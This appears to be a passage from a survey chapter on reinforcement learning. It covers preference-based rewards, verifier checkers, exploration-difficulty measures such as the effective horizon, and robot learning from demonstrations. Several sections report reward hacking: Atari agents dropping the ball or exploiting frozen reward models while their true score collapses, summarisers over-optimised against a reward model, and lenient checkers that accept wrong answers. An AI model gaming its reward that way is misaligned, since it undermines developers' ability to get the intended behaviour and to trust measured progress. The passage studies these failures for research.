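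In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters marked clips down when the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call *reward pits*, where the agent repeats a fruitless movement because it keeps earning predicted reward.

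The potential-based bonus described earlier avoids this problem because it cancels out when the agent returns to where it started. Rewards learned from a rater's judgements of separate clips aren't guaranteed to cancel, because the rater sees less than two seconds at a time and can't tell that the agent has already made the same promising move a hundred times.

Simple mistakes also explain part of the difference. Raters mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Adding errors at that rate to scripted labels barely hurt performance in most games but hurt it badly in Montezuma's Revenge.

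Continued labelling can repair some of these faults. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their game score collapsed. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels for Pong at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Labels therefore need to be collected throughout training.

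The same group also compared their learned reward with the true one, using demonstrations in both cases. The agents with learned rewards scored higher on Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500), but lower on the other seven games, including Seaquest (500 against 12,400). The figures for the true reward came from an earlier study by Hester and colleagues, so differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that preferences will usually beat a game's own score.

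### Why sparse rewards produce uninformative labels

With scripted labels, preferences are least useful where the native reward is sparse, because two clips without any reward count as a tie. A tie only trains the reward model to give both clips the same total.

In Montezuma's Revenge, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. A clip lasts 25 steps, so roughly one pair of clips in 10,000 includes a reward. If all 6,800 labels in Ibarz and colleagues' full schedule compared clips of random play, an average of 0.7 pairs would be informative. In a game that gave a reward about every 100 steps, more than a third of the pairs would be informative.

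A person can break such ties by noticing that one character is nearer to the key. Human labels could beat a sparse native reward this way, but the rater must know what counts as progress, and the approach brings back the risk of reward pits.

### Is learning from preferences harder in theory?

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked what an agent loses when it has only comparisons. They proposed an interface between the rater and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. Whenever the algorithm asks for the reward of an attempt, the interface works as follows:

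1. It checks whether the functions on its list roughly agree on how much better or worse the attempt is than a fixed reference attempt. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
2. If they disagree, it asks the rater to compare the two attempts many times and converts the share of wins into a reward. Under the preference formula, winning 73% of the comparisons means a difference of 1.
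3. It removes the functions that do not fit the new answer.

The algorithm then needs no more practice than its guarantee requires with the true reward, provided it can tolerate small errors. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most proportional to

d² / (α² · g²)

Here d measures how complicated the reward can be, and g is the error in reward that the algorithm tolerates. For a task with few states, d is roughly the number of states times the number of actions. The formula does not include the amount of practice, so an agent that practises ten times as long does not need ten times as many labels.

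The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. If differences never exceed 1, α is about 0.2 under the preference formula. If they can reach 5, it is about 0.007, and the bound on comparisons is almost 900 times higher. When a difference is that large, the rater nearly always gives the same answer, so the share of wins is a poor measure of its size.

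A rater who never makes mistakes is the extreme case. Suppose one plan always leads to a decent result, while another leads to an excellent or a poor one with equal probability. If the decent result is worth 1, the excellent one 3 and the poor one 0, the gamble averages 1.5 and is better than the safe plan. If the excellent result is worth only 1.5, the gamble averages 0.75 and the safe plan is better. An error-free rater ranks the results in the same order either way, so no number of comparisons can show which plan to choose. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify when the rater makes no mistakes or when the curve is unknown.

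The scripts in the Atari experiments were error-free raters of this kind. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. They give this as one reason for the poor Seaquest scores, since the labels did not show how much more the agent earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

The theorem shows that preferences can match the native reward, but not why they would beat it. It assumes that the rater judges by the native reward, and it leaves exploration to the reinforcement learning algorithm. An algorithm that needs a trillion attempts to open a combination lock still needs a trillion with preferences. Any gain has to come from something outside the theorem, such as a rater's knowledge of what progress looks like or a neural network that learns more easily from a smoother reward.

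Human preferences may not fit any reward function. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a *von Neumann winner* instead of a best policy. This is a policy that may choose at random and that raters prefer to any other policy at least half the time. They show that ordinary methods for two-player games can find one.

### When any reward will do

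An agent that performs well with a learned reward may not have needed it. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on existing recordings after reversing the signs of the true rewards or replacing them with zeros or random numbers. On many datasets the agents still did well, sometimes better than with the true reward.

One of the tasks was Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. Recordings end when the robot falls, so the longest ones usually show the best hopping. Offline algorithms avoid situations missing from the data, and the surest way to do that is to stay upright. The agent therefore learns to hop regardless of the rewards. HalfCheetah is a running task whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how good the running is. With wrong rewards, HalfCheetah agents in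 most cases did at best about as well as a policy trained to imitate the data. Agents trained with wrong rewards also did worse on recordings from a wide mixture of policies, which show many ways to survive without doing the task.

Shin and colleagues found the same problem while looking for tasks on which to test preference learning. Their table includes these returns, with the average reward of the dataset as the constant:

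| Recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Merging traffic, random driving | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Medium maze, random destinations | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the first two datasets, a method that learned nothing from its labels could still appear to match the true reward. The maze recordings lead to many destinations, so the agent needs a reward to learn which one to reach. When six volunteers labelled clips of the maze, the best version of Shin and colleagues' method scored 123, close to the 135 with the true reward and far above the scores with uninformative rewards. This is good evidence that the high score came from the labels.

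A fair test therefore needs an agent trained with a constant or random reward on the same data. Shin and colleagues kept only tasks on which uninformative rewards cost at least 20% of performance, on a scale that takes the random policy into account. Li and colleagues turn the same idea into a score:

data bias = best return / (best return − worst return with a wrong reward)

If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three wrong rewards gives 90, the score is 10. If the worst gives 20, the score is 1.25. A forecaster can run this check before paying for any labels. A high score means labels would improve the return little.

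Practice in the environment can also reveal the goal to the agent. Christiano and colleagues noticed that the agent can learn that falling matters if episodes end when the robot falls. They removed these endings and blacked out the score on the Atari screen, so that the agent could learn what to do only from the labels. When raters also shape the reward, a further comparison with scripted labels helps separate the value of their hints from the value of learning a reward at all.

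### Summaries that people prefer

Language tasks provide clearer cases of a native reward that misses what people want. An early example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts. ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, so a good summary in different words can score badly.

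"Learning to summarize from human feedback" trained a reward model on about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries. It then trained the summariser to maximise the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. People preferred the resulting summaries to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger preference-trained model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

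To compare the reward model with ROUGE, the researchers had a model write several summaries of each post and kept the one that each metric scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward model. ROUGE scores matched human choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both summaries were good ones from the preference-trained models.

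Training for too long against an earlier version of the reward model produced summaries that people liked less and less, even as the predicted reward kept rising. The study also didn't train a model on new demonstrations that took as much rater time to collect, so it does not show whether preference labels were the best use of that time.

### Adding preferences to an automatic checker

More recent work covers tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The textbook-style guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends using a checker wherever one exists, because it takes few resources to run, gives consistent results, and is harder to exploit than a learned reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes checkers as less noisy, but notes that correct answers may be rare and that a checker usually captures only a narrow idea of quality.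 It presents the two kinds of reward as complementary.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested several on mathematics problems whose answers can take many forms. One accepted only 10% of the correct answers, and the best accepted 68%. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the correct answers, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

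The HERO method uses the checker to sort answers into right and wrong, then the reward model to rank them within each group. Wrong answers might receive rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, for example, and right ones between 0.9 and 1.1. The ranking matters because training compares several answers to the same question. With the checker alone, answers that are all wrong would receive equal rewards and the model would learn nothing from them, much like an agent whose clips all end in ties.

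On problems that are hard to check, a small model scored 66.3 when trained with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone, and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Simply blending the two rewards made training unstable. The result supports using a denser reward, but it is weaker evidence about human preferences, because developers train most reward models for mathematics on problems with checkable answers. A better checker might also have produced part of the gain.

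*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical questions and to judging whether flaws in a clinical trial could bias its results. It ranks correct answers to a question above wrong ones, then orders the answers within each group using a model that scores their reasoning. The best answer receives a training weight of 2 and the worst −2, with equal steps between them. If two of five answers are correct, those two receive 2 and 1, and the wrong ones receive 0, −1 and −2. The table shows average accuracy for models of the same size.

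| Training signal | Bias in trials | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 57.7% | 62.7% |
| Reasoning score only | 54.7% | No usable result |
| Checker first, then reasoning score | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Automatic checks of each reasoning step | 60.8% | Not available |

The combination beat the plain checker by two or three points, but where a program could check each step of the reasoning, step-by-step checking did better still. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from more detailed feedback, which people can supply when no program can. These reasoning scores also did not purely measure human preference, since the medical scoring model drew on clinical guidelines.

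A checker that accepts wrong answers is a more serious problem than one that is too strict. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses when training on a checker that is too lenient raises the reward while correctness falls. It shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect these errors, because an accepted mistake looks the same as a correct answer. The paper proposes auditing some of the answers separately and using the results to correct the reward. In its experiments, which included a language model, this reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct responses.

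## Can exploration difficulty be measured before training?

Demonstrations save the most time on tasks where an agent without them would search for a very long time, so a forecaster needs to estimate the length of that search before training starts. The usual guide is how often the task gives rewards. Tasks with sparse rewards are often hard and tasks with frequent rewards are often easy, but a task with sparse rewards can also be easy, and one with frequent rewards can be hard.

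### Sparse rewards that are easy to learn from

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) compares three small tasks that differ only in their rewards. In each task the agent makes a series of choices, and one sequence is best. The first task rewards only the complete sequence, as the combination lock does. The second gives a point for every correct choice until the first mistake. The third gives the same points as the second, but all at the end.

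The table shows what happens with 20 steps and four options per step if the agent makes one choice and then acts at random.

| Reward | Average return after the right first choice | After a wrong first choice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the complete sequence | 1 in 275 billion | 0 | Very hard |
| 1 for each correct choice | 1.33 | 0 | Easy |
| The same points, paid at the end | 1.33 | 0 | Easy |

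The third task, like the first, gives a reward only once per attempt, but trying each option once is enough to find the right first choice. The difficulty depends on whether random play yields noticeably more reward after a good choice than after a bad one. The reward's delay matters much less, although a neural network may need more training to learn which choices led to a late reward.

The same study includes versions of real games cut off after a fixed number of steps. The table shows the scores of random play and of an agent trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and explores by sampling actions from it. Each agent trained for up to five million steps.

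| Opening of the game | Random play | Best possible | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, 10 steps | About 0 | 10 | 10, after 114,000 steps |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 15 steps | About 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, 20 steps | 149 | 480 | 460 |
| Atlantis, 50 steps | 147 | 7,800 | 7,600 |

Random play almost never scores in CoinRun or Montezuma's Revenge, but PPO quickly learned CoinRun and made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge. Random play scores regularly in Ms. Pac-Man and Atlantis, yet PPO never found the best policy for either. It came close on both, so they are hard only when the last few per cent of the score matters.

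### Looking ahead, then playing at random

Laidlaw and colleagues turn this idea into a measure using a simple algorithm called *Greedy Over Random Policy* (GORP). It builds a policy one step at a time:

1. From the current state, it lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. It tries each sequence m times, continuing with random actions until the episode ends.
3. It averages the return of each sequence over its m attempts.
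4. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves to the next step and starts again.

An extra reward can make a task harder if it is small and nearby and draws GORP away from a bigger one further off, because the lookahead depth k then has to be larger. Suppose an agent can pick up a coin worth 0.3, which ends the episode, or enter a room with four doors, one of which hides a prize worth 1. With k = 1, GORP tests entering the room by picking a door at random afterwards, which earns 0.25 on average, so it chooses the coin. With k = 2, it tests every door after entering and finds the prize.

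The number of attempts m has to be larger when good and bad choices lead to similar results. It grows roughly in proportion to

Q · V / Δ²

Here Q is the average return of random play after an action, V is the best return still possible, and Δ is the gap between the averages of the best action and the next best. If the averages are 2 and 1 and the best possible return is 5, this comes to 10. If they are 2 and 1.9, it comes to 1,000. The formula assumes that no reward is negative.

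The *effective horizon*, H, combines the two numbers:

H = k + log_A(m)

A is the number of actions available at each step. For each k, m is the smallest number of attempts that lets GORP find the best policy at least half the time, and H uses whichever k gives the lowest total. At each of T steps, GORP tries A^k sequences m times each, and every attempt lasts T steps. The total is T × A^k × m × T steps of practice, which equals

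T² · A^H

In the first ten steps of Atlantis, for example, the game offers four actions, and GORP needs only k = 1 and m = 2. The effective horizon is therefore 1 + log₄(2) = 1.5, and the total is 10² × 4^1.5 = 800 steps. Direct counting gives the same total, because GORP tries each of the four actions twice at each of the ten steps, which makes 80 attempts of ten steps. In practice, GORP also needed 800 steps, while PPO needed 11,000 and DQN 14,000. Trying half of all possible sequences would take 5.2 million steps.

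In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps, or 25 seconds of play, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. With three actions, that means about 184 million steps, compared with roughly 10^25 for trying half of all sequences. A more careful calculation reduces the bound to 8.1 and the total to 18 million. PPO solved the task in 329,000 steps and DQN in 40,000, so even the estimate of 18 million was far too high.

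Effective horizons are comparable only between tasks with the same number of actions. The opening of Montezuma's Revenge has an effective horizon of at most 8.2, slightly less than the 9.1 for 70 steps of Freeway. But Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions at each step and Freeway has three, so its estimate is 4.2 trillion steps, compared with 111 million for Freeway. Its k is only 1, because the action that looks best under random play is the best, but GORP needs about a billion attempts per action to identify it.

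### A test on 155 tasks

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 tasks. It contains 67 Atari tasks, 55 levels of the Procgen games (video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent moves around a grid of rooms, sometimes opening doors with keys. A program visited every state of each task and recorded where every action led and what reward it gave. In every task, the same actions always have the same result.

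In 104 of the 155 tasks, the best policy is to take the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random. PPO solved 80 of these 104 tasks within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. Predicting success on tasks with this property and failure on the rest would have been right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for predicting success on every task.

The effective horizon also accounts for how many attempts are needed to see which action is best. The table compares it with four older measures. Rank correlation shows how well a measure orders the solved tasks by the number of steps the algorithm needed, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the measure correctly predicts whether the algorithm will succeed.

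| Measure | What it counts | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | All possible sequences of actions | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |
| Covering length | Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Planning window | Steps of lookahead needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
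| Size of task | States × actions × steps | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Effective horizon | Lookahead followed by random play | 0.81 | 0.74 | 86% | 86% |

For PPO, the effective horizon is clearly the best of the five measures. It predicts how many steps PPO needs about as well as DQN's step counts do, which have a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. For DQN, two older measures come within a percentage point of the effective horizon's accuracy. DQN solved 117 of the tasks, so always predicting success would have been right 75% of the time.

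The accuracy figures also somewhat overstate how well the measures would predict results on new tasks. To turn a measure into a yes-or-no prediction, the researchers used the cut-off that worked best on the same 155 tasks, but a forecaster with a new task would have to choose it beforehand. Many of the tasks are also very similar. For example, BRIDGE includes Breakout and Freeway at eight different lengths each. The absolute estimates are also typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN.

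"Success" in this test means finding the best possible policy, so the PPO agent that scored 460 out of 480 in Ms. Pac-Man counts as a failure. Someone deciding whether to collect demonstrations would usually be satisfied with less. On tasks like this one, the measure can predict failure even though demonstrations would add little.

### Predicting the effect of a head start

A measure of difficulty helps predict the gain from demonstrations only if it also shows how much easier they would make the task. The effective horizon can do this because GORP can finish its attempts with any starting policy, including a clone of human play, instead of random actions.

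The calculation is simplest for a task with a single reward for reaching a goal. Suppose that from every position where success is still possible, the starting policy goes on to reach the goal with probability at least p. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the effective horizon is then at most

1 + log_A(ln(2T) / p)

Take an invented task with 30 steps and five actions. If random play reaches the goal once in 100,000 attempts and a clone reaches it once in ten, the formula gives:

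| Starting policy | p | Effective horizon, at most | Steps of practice, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 100,000 | 9.0 | 1.8 billion |
| Clone | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 184,000 |

The clone reduces the bound by a factor of 10,000, which is the ratio between the two chances of success. With a budget of five million steps, an agent that starts from the clone should learn the task, and one that starts from random play probably will not. If random play succeeded once in 20 attempts, the same clone would only halve the bound.

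This accounts for demonstrator competence and exploration difficulty in the same calculation. A cloned policy that succeeds less often than random play raises the bound, and one that never takes a necessary action makes it infinite. To avoid an infinite bound, the researchers trained their starting policies with a bonus for giving every action a nonzero probability.

They tested these predictions on 82 of the BRIDGE tasks, with PPO as the learning algorithm. For the Atari tasks, they cloned the starting policies from recordings in Atari-HEAD, a public dataset of human play. For the Procgen tasks, they started from agents already trained with PPO on 500 other levels, so those policies used no human data. BRIDGE contains only 55 Procgen tasks, so at least 27 of the 82 starting policies came from human play.

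Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon accurately predicted how much the starting policies changed the number of steps PPO needed, but the older measures did not. Three of the older measures do not depend on the starting policy, so they always predict no change. Predictions from the covering length were very inaccurate.

This is the most direct evidence that the benefit of human data can be calculated before training, but it has several weaknesses. The result combines human and machine-made policies, and the machine-made ones may account for most of the tasks. An agent trained on hundreds of levels of the same game differs from a person, so accurate predictions for the whole group don't guarantee accurate ones for human clones. PPO also starts from the clone's network, which has already learned to interpret the screen, and the effective horizon doesn't measure that advantage.

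The test covers only demonstrations used as a starting point for further practice, not agents that keep the recordings in memory or continue to imitate them throughout training. In experiments by Hester and colleagues, the agent with demonstrations ended far behind on Video Pinball after a long run. A measure based on the first few seconds of play is unlikely to predict that kind of harm.

A related test of reward shaping used 77 versions of the MiniGrid puzzles with extra rewards for approaching the goal, opening doors or picking up objects. It compared the predicted and actual changes in training time, but only for puzzles that the algorithm solved both with and without shaping.

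| Prediction | Rank correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 2.4-fold | 0.35 | 12-fold |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 2.1-fold | 0.70 | 12-fold |
| No change | 0 | 1.3-fold | 0 | 1.9-fold |

The effective horizon gives some idea of which puzzles benefit most from shaping, but predicting no change came closer to the typical result than the measure did. The figures therefore support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the measure accurately captures the effect of shaping. Leaving out the unsolved puzzles may partly explain the measure's weak performance, since shaping would have mattered most where it turned failure into success.

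### Where the calculation goes wrong

GORP learns what to do at each step separately, while a neural network can reuse a skill. In Pong, an agent that has learned to hit the ball in one rally can do so again in the next. For the first 30 steps of Pong, the estimate based on the effective horizon is about 5 billion steps, but PPO needed only 141,000 and DQN 97,000. The overestimate is even larger for the first ten steps of Enduro, where the estimate is about 350 billion and both algorithms needed fewer than 500,000. A forecaster relying on these estimates would have collected demonstrations that neither algorithm needed.

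The effective horizon also assumes that the agent explores at random. One MiniGrid puzzle, a grid crossed by several streams of lava, has only 85 states. The estimate based on the effective horizon is 1.2 trillion steps, and both PPO and DQN failed to solve the puzzle in five million. But an explorer that keeps track of untried actions and seeks them out would need at most 85 × 6 × 100 = 51,000 steps. Demonstrations would therefore look essential for PPO but almost unnecessary for the systematic explorer.

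The effective horizon is also a poor guide to exploration difficulty for agents with novelty bonuses, such as BYOL-Explore and Agent57, because they do not explore at random.

The computation required is an even bigger obstacle for a forecaster. Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete table of the task's states, actions and rewards. Building and analysing one took from less than a minute to about five days, with up to 128 processor threads and 500 gigabytes of memory. Training PPO or DQN for five million steps generally took two to eight hours, so on the larger tasks it would have been quicker to train the agent than to calculate the effective horizon.

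The tables also limited the study to tasks with at most 100 million states, so most of the Atari games in BRIDGE last only five or ten seconds. A small increase in length can change the result. With 20 steps of Kangaroo, the effective horizon is at most 3.7 and both algorithms succeed. With 30 steps, higher scores become possible but are much harder to find, so the bound rises to 24 and both algorithms fail to reach the best score.

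No one could build such a table for a full-length game. Laidlaw and colleagues instead ran GORP on seven Atari games of up to 30 minutes. It did better than both PPO and DQN on two games, and better than one of them on another three. This suggests that looking one step ahead and then playing at random is a surprisingly good strategy in long games too, but it doesn't show that anyone can calculate the effective horizon of such a game in advance.

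### Adding chance to the tasks

GORP depends on revisiting exactly the same state many times, which is impossible if the task involves chance. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replaced it with SQIRL (*shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning*). SQIRL trains a neural network to predict the return of random play from many states, then improves those predictions by looking a few steps ahead. The network can make predictions for states it has never seen, so SQIRL doesn't need to visit the same state twice.

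The effective horizon also needs a new definition. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it becomes

k + log_A(1 / Δ²)

where Δ is now the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best, in any state, after looking k steps ahead. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the result is 4.3. A gap of 0.01 raises it to 7.6, and the number of steps needed by a factor of 100. The guarantee for SQIRL grows exponentially only with this number and not with the full length of the task. It also depends on how difficult the returns are for the network to learn.

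The researchers tested SQIRL on the BRIDGE tasks, modified so that the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. In more than half of the modified tasks, choosing the action that looked best under random play still earned at least 95% of the possible return. The table shows how many of the 155 tasks each algorithm solved in five million steps.

| Algorithm | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
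| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. The number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both algorithms on three and lower than both on two.

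These results support the explanation behind the effective horizon, because an algorithm that relies on random play and a short lookahead succeeds on much the same tasks as PPO and DQN. They are less useful for forecasting, because the correlations compare one training run with another rather than with a number computed before training. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to search for suitable values of k and m on every task, so using SQIRL as a pilot could take more environment interaction than training PPO directly.

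### Cheaper measures

Many researchers rely on the list of Atari games in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016), which divides them into easy and hard exploration, then divides the hard ones by whether their rewards are dense or sparse. The hard games with sparse rewards include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye, where demonstrations later brought large gains. They also include Freeway, although PPO and DQN both solved up to 70 steps of it in BRIDGE. The BRIDGE version is easier to explore because each chosen action lasts half a second, long enough for random choices to move the chicken some distance.

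*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taiga, Fedus and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the list by adding several novelty bonuses to the same learning algorithm. The bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge but brought little or no improvement over ε-greedy exploration on the other hard games. The "hard exploration" games therefore do not all share one problem and one remedy. A list of games also can't be used to predict how hard exploration will be in a new task.

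*Random weight guessing*, which Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu described in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020), works on new tasks. The method creates many small neural networks with random weights, runs each for a few episodes without training, and measures the spread of their scores. If some do well, the task is probably easy. A thousand networks playing ten episodes of 100 steps each would use a million steps, which takes little time in a fast simulator.

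A network with random weights tends to take the same action in similar situations, unlike an agent that picks every action at random. In Minecraft, the network might hold down the attack button long enough to break a log, which the agent would almost never do. The two kinds of test can therefore give different results for the same task.

Furuta and colleagues turn the spread of scores into a single number in *Policy Information Capacity* (2021). It measures how much the choice of policy reveals about the return:

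capacity = uncertainty about the return − average uncertainty once the policy is known

If half of the random policies always score 0 and the other half always score 1, the capacity is one bit, because knowing the policy tells you the score. The capacity is zero if every policy scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, since any differences in score are then due to luck. Furuta and colleagues found that the capacity correlated more closely than simpler statistics, such as the variance of the returns, with how well standard algorithms did on a range of tasks.

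| Measure | What it requires on a new task | Cheap enough for a pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert list | Someone who knows the task and similar ones | Yes, but subjective |
| Effective horizon | A complete table of states, actions and rewards | Only for very small tasks |
| SQIRL | Repeated training runs | No |
| Random weight guessing or policy information capacity | Many episodes with untrained networks | Yes, in a fast simulator |
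| Success rates of random play and of a clone | Random attempts and a few demonstrations | Yes, if success is common enough to count |

The last row roughly approximates the calculation behind the test on starting policies. It can use attempts from the normal starting position, whereas the theorem requires the lowest chance of success from any useful position. It also ignores generalisation, so the ratio between the two rates is only a rough guide to the saving. Developers can make a similar estimate for language models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

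None of these pilot tests can measure how hard exploration is if no random attempt earns a reward. Every policy then gets the same score and the estimated information capacity is zero, whether the true chance of success is one in a million or one in a trillion. A thousand failures show only that the chance is probably below 0.3%. A physical arm making five-second attempts, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success, would take about 139 hours on average to succeed once.

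Frequent rewards do not prove that a task is easy either. In the example of the coin and the four doors, random policies would earn a range of returns, and the coin would still look like the better choice. Only a deeper lookahead, or a demonstration that ends with the prize, would reveal that choosing the coin is a mistake.

The success rate of a policy cloned from demonstrations is often easier to measure than that of random play, but the amount of exploration saved depends on both. If a policy cloned from ten demonstrations succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts and random play succeeds in none of 1,000, the forecaster can't tell whether the demonstrations would save a thousand hours of exploration or a million.

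## Which robot tasks need demonstrations?

A robot arm that needs ten seconds for each attempt and another ten to put the objects back takes more than five hours to make a thousand failed attempts, which would take very little time in a video game. A random movement can also break something, so engineers rarely let a physical robot explore for long.

The search is harder too. An Atari agent picks one of at most 18 actions, whereas a robot's action is a list of numbers, such as a speed for each joint. Even if each joint could only turn forward, turn back or stay still, an arm with seven joints would have 2,187 possible actions at every step, and a hand with 24 joints would have about 282 billion. The reward often comes only at the end, because it is easy to check whether a plug is in its socket but hard to score the movements that lead there.

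Practicing in a simulator avoids most of the time and expense of practicing on a physical robot, but it helps the physical robot only if simulated objects slide, bend and collide much as real ones do.

### Stacking blocks

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm with a two-fingered gripper. Each action consists of four numbers, three for the gripper's position and one for the distance between its fingers. The arm takes 50 actions a second. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations per task in virtual reality.

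The reward-only agent used *hindsight experience replay*, which lets it learn from failed attempts. If the arm pushes a block to the wrong place, training stores the attempt a second time as though that place had been the goal. Agents given demonstrations learned to push a block to a target four times faster than the reward-only agent and to slide a puck to a target twice as fast, although only 7 of the 100 sliding demonstrations had succeeded. The reward-only agent never learned the third task, lifting a block to a point in the air.

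Grasping was the obstacle because random movements almost never close the gripper around a block. None of the agent's attempts ended with a block in the air, so there were no lifts for hindsight to relabel as successes. In earlier research on the same task, half of the attempts began with the block already in the gripper, and lifting was then the easiest of the three tasks. With demonstrations instead of those starting positions, learning took about a million steps, or six hours of movement on a physical arm.

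Nair and colleagues then had the arm build towers of blocks. The first block is already in place, so a tower of two requires one grasp. The arm has one second for each block it adds. The table shows success rates.

| Tower | Reward comes for | Reward only | Cloning | Cloning, then practice | Practice with demonstrations throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | Complete tower | 0% | 65% | 65% | 99% |
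| 3 blocks | Complete tower | 0% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 blocks | Each block | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Agents trained only by practice or only by cloning could not build the taller towers. Starting practice from a cloned policy did not help either, because the untrained critic ruined that policy almost at once. The successful agents kept imitating the demonstrations during practice, except where the critic gave their own action a higher value.

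Agents needed still more help to build taller towers. When only the complete tower earned a reward, they stacked four blocks 1% of the time, or 54% if some attempts began from states in the demonstrations. With a reward for each block, starting some attempts this way raised success on six blocks from 4% to 32%. The results for four or more blocks come from only one or two training runs per method.

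The reward for each block also led agents that had the demonstrations in memory but did not imitate them to stop after placing one more block, because continuing risked knocking the tower down.

### A hand with 24 joints

Reward for intermediate progress might replace demonstrations if it works well enough. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) tested this with a simulated human-like hand on four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, hammering in a nail, unlatching and opening a door, and turning a pen in the fingers to a given angle.

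For each of the first three tasks, the researchers recorded 25 human demonstrations with a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset. This equipment gave no sense of touch, which made the pen hard to handle, so an agent trained at length on a shaped reward supplied the pen demonstrations. The table shows how many hours of robot movement the agents needed to succeed 90% of the time. All the agents used the same basic learning algorithm.

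| Task | Demonstrations, reward for success only | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a ball | 5.8 | 98 | Never |
| Hammer a nail | 6.1 | 50 | Never |
| Open a door | 4.7 | 16 | Never |
| Turn a pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

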